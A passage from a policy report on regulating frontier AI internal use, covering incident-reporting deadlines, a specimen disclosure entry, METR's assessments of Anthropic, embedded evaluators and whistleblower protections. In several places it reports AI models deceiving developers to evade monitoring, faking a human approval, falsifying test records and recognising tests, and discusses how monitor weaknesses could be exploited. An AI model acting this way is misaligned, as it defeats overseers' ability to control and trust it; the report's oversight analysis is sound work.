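- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

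The EU Code sets its deadlines by the type of harm.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 72 hours, if it meets the definition | 2 days |
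| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 72 hours, if it meets the definition | 5 days |
| A person dies | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 72 hours, if it meets the definition | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 72 hours, if it meets the definition | 15 days |

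The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's rules. As with drug safety reports, it also matters when the clock starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its decision. The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. After the initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

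Neither state requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet, whereas the EU Code requires a report within five days. The gap in the state laws is serious because theft is the hardest of these harms to undo, and the authorities would want to know before anyone used the stolen copy.

The Hugging Face intrusion would also be a hard case in California. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. Some agents falsified records in a test meant to measure hacking, but the falsifications were small, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI learned on 19 July that its model was responsible, its initial report would have been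 due by 24 July. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, although it is disputed how far the AI Act applies to a research model that its developer never meant to release.

### What is in force and what the public can see

California's duties have applied since January 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers can submit their internal-use summaries, and both developers and the public can report incidents. The page has no reports from Cal OES, and the law doesn't require any until 1 January 2027, when the agency must start producing yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Those reports don't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies have submitted one.

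New York's law takes effect on the same day, and its office must produce yearly reports starting in January 2028. The office will also publish a list of registered large developers.

In the EU, where the duties are already enforceable, companies that sign the Code give the AI Office their full Model Reports. The public gets only summaries, published "as necessary".

### The 42 days before Mythos Preview's announcement

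Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Its filings are confidential and it may have told the authorities more than it had to, so the table shows only what the rules required. The table assumes that the model was above California's compute threshold and that giving the model to selected partners counted as deployment. The last column shows what an authority would have known if companies had to send a notice at first internal use, followed by a full report within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues suggest the 14-day deadline for cases where a change significantly undermines a company's existing argument for safety.

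| Date | Cal OES | EU AI Office | With a notice at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February (day 0) | Nothing due | Perhaps a notice about training compute | The model exists, who is using it and for what |
| 10 March (day 14) | Nothing due unless there is an incident | Nothing new | The company's full argument that internal use is safe |
| 31 March (day 35) | A summary, if the company reports by calendar quarter | Nothing new | Any important change since the full report |
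| 7 April (day 42) | The public transparency report | The Model Report or an interim version, if the model is now on the EU market | The authority has known about the model for six weeks |
| 28 April (day 63) | Nothing new | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Nothing new |
| 23 May (day 88) | A summary, if the company last filed on 23 February | Nothing new | Nothing new |

New York would have received no information under its own law, which wasn't yet in force. If the same thing happened in 2027, the state's office would receive a summary at about the same time as California's.

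Quarterly summaries fall due about every 91 days. If staff start using a model at a random point in that cycle and the public learns of it 42 days later, the chance that a summary falls due in between is 42/91, or about 46%. So slightly more than half the time, a regulator relying on these summaries would hear about the model no earlier than the public. If the company chose to report every six months, the chance that the regulator would hear first would fall to about 23%.

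An incident report might have come sooner. An early version of Mythos Preview wrote a script to fake a person's approval, which seems to be the kind of deception covered by the states' definition. But Anthropic would have had to report it only if it showed materially greater catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably decide that one crude attempt did not.

A notice at first use could be a single page with the start date, the number of users, their tasks, the model's permissions, the largest inference budget and a comparison with the company's best public model. In this case, the regulator could have asked for the results of Anthropic's 24-hour review in February. It could also have given the agencies that protect government computers weeks' warning of a rise in newly discovered software flaws.

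The notice wouldn't give the regulator control over internal use, since neither state's law lets its office order a company to stop using a model internally. But it would take little effort, and New York might not need a new statute to require it. Its office can consider additional reporting requirements, although a company might challenge one that went this far.

### What a good report contains

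Two proposals from 2026 set out what companies should report. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to argue that their internal use is acceptably safe, with evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of models and employees. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A good report would use both, because making an argument requires a company to explain why its evidence matters, and standard questions make it easier to compare companies.

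This table combines the most useful items from the two proposals. The proposals leave open who should receive many of them, so the last column goes beyond both and lists recipients based on how much each detail would help an attacker or a competitor.

| Item | What an overseer learns from it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model's abilities differ from those of public models | How far public test scores lag behind what the company can do | Public, in general terms; regulator, with scores and test budgets |
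| Share of software tasks the model can complete in the company's own code | How close the company is to automating its research | Regulator; public, as a rounded figure |
| Share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work | Whether the company is putting more of its computing into its own research | Regulator; public, after a delay |
| Tasks and permissions | What a faulty model or a disloyal employee could reach | Public, by type of task; regulator, in detail |
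| How long the model works without human direction | How much could go wrong before anyone notices | Public, as minutes, hours or days; regulator, in detail |
| Share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews, and how | Whether a flaw could pass unnoticed into the next model | Regulator |
| Misbehaviour in tests and daily work | Whether the model tends to break rules | Regulator, promptly; public, once the company has fixed any weakness |
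| Results of attempts to fool the monitors, with misses and false alarms | Whether the safeguards work in practice | Outside assessor, in full; regulator, in summary |
| Number of people with each kind of access, and how the company vets them | How easily an employee could misuse or copy the model | Regulator, in a confidential annex |
| Forbidden uses, and planned responses to misbehaviour | What the company has promised to do | Public |

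If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four: how the model differs from public ones, which safeguards it has, how much of the training code human experts review, and which misbehaviour the company looks for and how it will respond. These priorities are sensible, but they omit the scale of use. OpenAI could have answered all four in September without disclosing that about 10,000 copies of its model were at work.

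Neither proposal would have companies report the largest inference budget for a single project, though both cover inference in other ways. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use but decided this was less important. But a regulator needs a start date to tell whether a report is late and a budget to tell whether the tests were big enough, and a company could report each in one line.

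Delaney and colleagues also set standards for how a company writes its report. The company should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state its uncertainty, and put the details of its tests in a technical annex so that others can repeat them. If it leaves out a standard kind of evidence, it should explain why. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, which explained that the model's limited skill as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, a reader can't tell whether a test was skipped because it was unnecessary or for some other reason.

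The proposal limits paperwork by covering only systems riskier than anything the company has released. If several models are similar, the company can report on just the riskiest, as long as it explains why its argument also applies to the others. When little has changed, the quarterly report can mostly confirm the previous one and update figures such as the number of users and incidents.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report on internal use over a new section in the system card that comes with each release. Adding a section would be less work, but it might leave out research that isn't linked to a particular product. If a company never released the model, there might be no system card at all.

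### A specimen entry

The entry below is for the imaginary company with 2,000 staff, two weeks after it gave 200 of them access to a new model. All figures are illustrative.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Unreleased general-purpose model. The test team received it on 3 February. Another 200 staff began real work with it on 24 February. |
| Capability | Solves 50% of 200 hacking tasks at $1,000 per task, and probably 56% to 87% at $100,000. The company's best public model solves 35% at $1,000. |
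| Largest inference budget | $100,000 per task in planned tests; $1,000 per project for other staff. No project has run more than 20 agents at once. |
| Tasks | Coding and AI research. The model can write training code but cannot approve it. |
| Autonomy | A typical session lasts 40 minutes without human direction; the longest lasted 31 hours. A person reads every change to training code. |
| Safeguards | The model works on copies of the company's code and has no internet access. A monitor reads every session. It caught 46 of 50 planted cases of misbehaviour and raised a false alarm in 1% of ordinary sessions. |
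| Open doubts | The monitor's four misses were all in sessions longer than ten hours. Nobody has tested more than 20 agents together. In 8% of tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently at work. |

The monitor caught 46 of the 50 planted cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 81% (the lower end of a 95% interval). A regulator should ask how many of the planted cases were in long sessions. If only five were, the monitor missed four of them and is close to useless for that kind of work. The company could then limit sessions to ten hours until it has a better monitor.

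The public version could omit that the monitor fails in long sessions, because an employee or a model could exploit that weakness. The company should still disclose that it removed a detail about a safeguard, and explain why. California's SB 53 already requires companies to give this kind of explanation for redactions in the documents they publish under the law, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

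### Arguments against disclosure

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy or show that it has started training a new model long before release. They suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay. The delay should end on a fixed date, perhaps six months after first use, rather than at release, because a company may never release the model. Where exact figures would reveal too much, the company could publish a range or the change since the last report.

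Companies already publish this sort of information when they choose to. OpenAI announced how many agents and tokens it had used on the Navier–Stokes problem, and how many hours the work took. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. It is therefore hard to argue that such figures are too sensitive for a confidential report to a regulator.

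A public report might also push competitors to move faster. If one company revealed that it had moved half its computing to automated research, others might feel they had to follow. This is a good reason to keep computing figures out of public reports, at least for a while. But secrecy doesn't prevent races either. OpenAI's team attempted Navier–Stokes after hearing only a rumour. Nobody knows whether accurate reports would speed companies up more than rumours do.

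A stronger objection to publishing details of safeguards is that they could **help attackers**. A thief or a disloyal employee could use a description of how a monitor works to avoid it, which is why Delaney and colleagues put insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI model might read the report. Anything a company publishes online may end up in the training data of its next model, so a detailed public account of a monitor's weaknesses could reach the model that the monitor is supposed to watch.

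Some safety information is less sensitive. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to train good behaviour, which it can usually describe openly, from the particular safeguards that catch violations. Reports to regulators also carry some risk, because an office that holds descriptions of every company's weak points is an attractive target for spies. The regulator should receive the results of security tests, but it seldom needs the technical details of a successful attack. An outside assessor can examine those details on the company's own computers.

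It is uncertain how much staff time reporting would take. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models and set up a process. Later reports can reuse test results and system cards. They also warn that if changes are frequent, companies may rush their reports or fill them in badly. Limiting full reports to important changes reduces this problem, and the biggest companies can certainly handle the work. It would be harder for a company with only a handful of safety staff, since the same people would have to run the tests and write about them.

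The most serious weakness is that nobody can check the risk summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that the two states do not receive the evaluation data behind them and have no independent way to verify them. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be used against them later. This may be too optimistic, because an untested claim could stay on file for years, particularly if the model is never released.

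Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines in California can reach $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025), and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI's September work on a few mathematics problems would have cost about $15 million at public prices, so a fine alone won't deter a frontier developer, though damage to its reputation might. California's law, unlike New York's, also protects employees who assess these risks if they report problems. These employees are better placed than anyone in government to notice a false summary.

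Disclosure can also make companies less willing to look for problems. If a company has to publish every worrying test result, its managers may prefer not to run the tests. Keeping early findings confidential and requiring companies to explain any missing evidence both make this less likely. A regulator should also respond more severely to a problem a company failed to look for than to one it found and reported.

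These objections justify delaying and redacting public reports, but not keeping a regulator uninformed for six weeks. The lack of verification is a reason to strengthen the reports, because even a summary that nobody can fully check commits the company to an account that employees, an assessor or later incidents may contradict.

### Signs of a poor report

A reader with no access to the model can still spot many weak reports. Some common signs are:

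- The report gives test scores without the inference budget, or the tests used a smaller budget than staff do.
- It lists safeguards but doesn't mention any attempt to defeat them.
- It reports no misbehaviour at all after months of heavy use. Since Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in a small fraction of Mythos Preview's responses, a perfect record more likely means that nobody was looking closely.
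- It compares the model only with last week's version, so that a series of small changes never counts as a large one.
- It contains no argument against its own conclusion, or gives exact figures where the evidence supports only a range.
- It leaves out a standard test, or redacts a passage, without explaining why.
- It defends a weak safeguard by pointing out that competitors have nothing better.
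- It is nearly identical to the previous report although the model has new permissions or many more users.

Any one of these signs may only mean the staff were in a hurry. A regulator who sees several should pick one entry and ask for the records behind it, such as transcripts of every case the monitor missed. The EU's AI Office can ask companies that have signed the Code for more samples from their tests. Cal OES has no clear power to demand the underlying data, so a company could refuse its request, though a refusal would also be informative.

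## Giving outside assessors access to unreleased models

Outside assessors can sometimes see the records behind a company's reports, which Cal OES has no clear power to demand. But they need the company's permission for almost everything, often including what they publish. An assessor who starts work before agreeing on terms with the company may later be denied access to the model or prevented from publishing the findings.

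### Terms to settle first

A written agreement should cover at least these points:

- Models: which unreleased versions the assessor may run, and with which safeguards off. The company should list every model its staff use, since an assessor can't ask about a model that nobody has mentioned.
- Data: raw records as well as summaries. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".
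- Staff: whom the assessor may interview, and whether managers will be in the room.
- Time: enough days to follow up surprises, and early enough for the findings to affect a decision.
- Inference budget: as much as the largest internal project gets, if the assessor is going to test the model, plus enough tokens to search the logs.
- Pay and independence: who pays, and whether any of the assessors own shares in the company or hope to work there.
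- Redaction: who decides what to remove and on what grounds, and whether the assessor may tell readers that something is missing.
- Publication: whether the company can stop the report, or cancel part of the work without anyone outside finding out.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly share sensitive details safely with trusted third parties, through the secure channels that auditors already use elsewhere. Assessors still won't always get everything on the list. Even if they give up the other items, they should probably keep the right to say publicly what the company refused or removed, because readers can allow for a gap they know about.

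### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious published case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October, or nearly 140 working days in total. By comparison, the three people who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had 18 working days on site between them. METR's team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

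Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and its own forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of how fast models improve, since a few weeks of testing would have revealed little about a two-year trend. But a study of whether a particular model is safe should include that access, because without it the assessors would be relying on the company's own tests.

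Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, and it told readers about the change. If METR had been unable to disclose it, readers would not have known that the check had been planned.

METR took no money from Anthropic, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

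### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It could date unreleased models by when most employees got access, which puts them on the same timeline as models on sale.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
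|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is too narrow for a policy decision because it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how hard the tasks are. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

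Data on the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace, which Mowshowitz notes someone who looked only at public models could argue. These data also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI would be adding 0.24 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher described trying many ideas that would once have taken too long to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

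In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run, and the experiment may still fail.

The published scores make it likely that progress has sped up, but the full range of estimates extends almost to no change. The stronger claim that the pace is "about double, and mostly because of AI" relies heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the headline figure.

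### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

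Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the report's most important finding for anyone deciding whether to slow down, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind it. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

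That defence works less well for the August risk report, whose public and private versions Brinsa compares. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

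The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research anywhere near that precisely. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a serious threshold for automated research, so readers needed to know about the doubt. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, when the private version showed that it couldn't tell. It's hard to see how admitting this uncertainty would have helped a competitor build anything.

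METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the acceleration assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further, concluding from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra did not work on her METR colleagues' review and had not seen the unredacted text.

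Anthropic had written in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The public had to wait more than two months after the August report to learn how close the judgment had been. The amendment doesn't show that METR's findings changed the company's mind.

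### A lighter review with no redactions

METR staff had published a different kind of review on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes and some improvements to the method.

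A company has little to remove when assessors see little sensitive material, so this exercise was not necessarily the more open of the two. Assessors who read a risk report closely can find a weak argument or a missing test, but they will seldom discover a fact that the company left out.

A company's power to veto publication also affects how much readers should trust the reviews that do appear. Suppose a company commissions five reviews and blocks the two most critical. The public sees three fairly favourable reviews, all without redactions, and does not know the other two exist. A simple remedy is to announce every review when it starts, with its scope and a publication date.

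In its review of the February report, METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly on the fact that the model had been on sale for some time and nobody had reported that it could automate a key field. Neither kind of evidence exists for an internal model that outsiders can't use, so a review of one would have to rely on documents alone.

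Assessors also find different problems through hands-on work. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, one from each, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. An agreement for this kind of work should therefore let the assessors return to check the fixes.

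### Should assessors publish evidence or check claims?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside assessors should produce much more concrete evidence about risk, and publish as much of it as they can, before checking companies' safety claims. Much of the discussion about outside assessors assumes they would start with those claims. But she thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the assessors weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the published evidence means.

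She expects three groups to benefit. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help set standards. The public could tell a competent assessor from one that is just friendly to the company, because a poor investigation is harder to hide when its methods and evidence are published along with its verdict.

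Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which she considers fairly transparent, left out the prompts and code the investigators used.

The companies also have serious reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish's point about helping rivals concerns safety as well as profit, because if rapid progress is dangerous, a public account of how one company doubled its pace could make the danger worse.

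Secrets can also leak from assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods. A description of a new training technique might save a competitor months. The date staff started using a model, or a statement that the company can't rule out having crossed its own threshold, would help a competitor very little. Estimates of algorithmic progress are somewhere in between, because they show what is possible but not how to do it.

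The main difficulty is that the company, which has the most to hide, decides which category a fact belongs to. The company could instead be required to explain to the assessor how a competitor or attacker would use each item it wants removed. A regulator could hold the complete text and overrule weak explanations. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

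Assessors can still usefully check simple factual claims, such as whether a company logged every run of a model, and their answers can be credible without publishing the logs. Cotra's case for publishing the evidence is much stronger for matters of judgement, such as whether those logs show that the model is safe.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models themselves. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what other companies did.

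Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to get access to unreleased models and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and a place to work, though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.

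| | Misalignment review (published 20 October) | Acceleration assessment (published 5 November) | Embedded team (announced 15 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three | Equivalent of two and a half full-time for 11 weeks | Six, on an ongoing basis |
| What they can use | The internal risk report | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools |
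| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto or redact; did neither | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |

Anthropic's decision to give up the veto is an improvement. But it didn't need a veto to keep most of METR's best evidence on acceleration out of public view, so the next few reports will reveal more about the new terms than the announcement did.

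Critics doubt that METR can do the job at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. In accounting, someone who had lived with or dated people at a company normally could not audit it.

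The criticism about social ties is fair, but the problem may be hard to fix, because few people can judge frontier models and most of them know each other. METR should at least publish each assessor's connections, as it did for the colleague with the job offer. Its finances look less worrying, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so no single company could ruin it by refusing to pay. AI companies do give it free tokens, though, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

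METR depends more on access. It noted in its November report that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence. A less confident assessor, or one with no other work, might have kept quiet.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture's independence is harder to judge than METR's because Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Before relying on Accenture's findings, a reader would want to know how much that partnership is worth and whether its evaluators are involved in it.

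### The White House Accord

The other companies have made a much vaguer promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after deployment.
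2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The mention of training is important because it covers models the companies haven't released. The board committee is also useful because an outside assessor can report to people who don't answer to the chief executive.

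But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". A company could hire a friendly auditor for a week, give it documents but no access to the model, send the result to the board and claim to have met its commitment. The signatories also agreed to work on common standards, and the accord leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

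### Inspectors with a legal right to be there

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and nuclear inspectors are a similar precedent. In both industries, inspectors work inside the company for years, and the company can't dismiss them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant site. Federal regulations require the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, as long as they follow the usual security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors normally have to leave a site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people there. These arrangements may become lighter, since the president ordered the commission in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations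 and reduce the burden of reactor oversight.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks, stations examiners permanently at the largest ones. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Senior examiners who leave the agency generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. Under such a rule, a METR assessor who had just finished a long project at Anthropic couldn't have accepted a job there.

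In both industries, companies pay for much of the oversight through compulsory fees, but they can't choose the inspector or stop paying after a bad report. Industry money therefore doesn't have to compromise an assessor, though it is a much bigger problem when the company can also choose the assessor.

The nuclear commission publishes most of its inspection reports, apart from security details, while bank examiners' findings are confidential. The bank itself generally may not reveal them, partly because news of a weakness could start a run. AI companies might prefer the banking model, and it would suit information about how to steal a model's weights. It would be a bad fit for evidence about whether models can be controlled, because outside scientists still have a lot to contribute on that question. Banking supervisors can check a bank against detailed rules on capital and lending, and nuclear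 inspectors can check a plant against its licence, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI.

Even a large permanent team can miss things. In 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on trades by a unit in London, the *New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners were working at the bank, but none was assigned to that unit. Six evaluators at an AI company could easily miss a secret project if the company told them only about its main model. They should be able to see the company's full computing accounts, where a large project is hard to hide, and choose what to examine.

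A law on standing access to AI companies would therefore have to give assessors the right to enter, to run any model in internal use and to talk to staff, and give somebody the power to act on what the assessors find. METR can publish a critical report but can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas the nuclear commission can suspend a plant's licence.

### Employees who speak up

An assessor with good data may still not know what to ask for. Employees often know, but they will help only if they believe they won't lose their jobs for it.

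On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

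The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers shared something that a written policy covered but honestly believed their work required it. Companies need rules about confidential information, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from them. But if staff can't tell which conversations with an assessor are allowed, most will probably say less to be safe, whatever the company intended. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rule it says the three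 broke.

California's SB 53 would not clearly have helped them. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many safety researchers. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

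However, SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Nor does it protect an engineer on a product team who comes across a dangerous result but has no responsibility for safety. And many remarks that would be useful to an assessor, such as "that test was too easy" or "ask about the other model", don't concern anything close to a catastrophe.

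Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, and must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This is worth having, but it depends on the company investigating itself.

The EU's rules are broader in some respects. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. US nuclear workers, including contractors' staff, have been protected for decades when they raise safety concerns with their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They can therefore talk safely to a plant inspector, whereas SB 53 does not protect workers at AI companies who talk to an evaluator.

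California could fix this by adding approved outside assessors to its list. Without waiting for that, a company can state in the assessor's contract that any employee may answer questions in private, except on a few topics listed in advance, and that no manager may ask afterwards who said what. It should then send the same text to all staff, because the promise won't persuade employees to talk if only the lawyers have read it.

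## Deciding whether to release, restrict, hold back or stop

Employees and assessors can warn a company about a model, but the company's leaders must decide what to do with it. They have more options than the two people often describe, which are releasing the model now or waiting until it is safer. Waiting is also usually less cautious than it sounds, because staff normally keep using the model in the meantime.

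### Six options

The table covers the five hazards of internal use, plus misuse by customers, which begins only when outsiders get access.

| Option | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves or worsens |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Secrecy about what the model can do; reliance on the company's own tests | Adds misuse by customers; helps rivals with their research; leaves the hazards of internal use |
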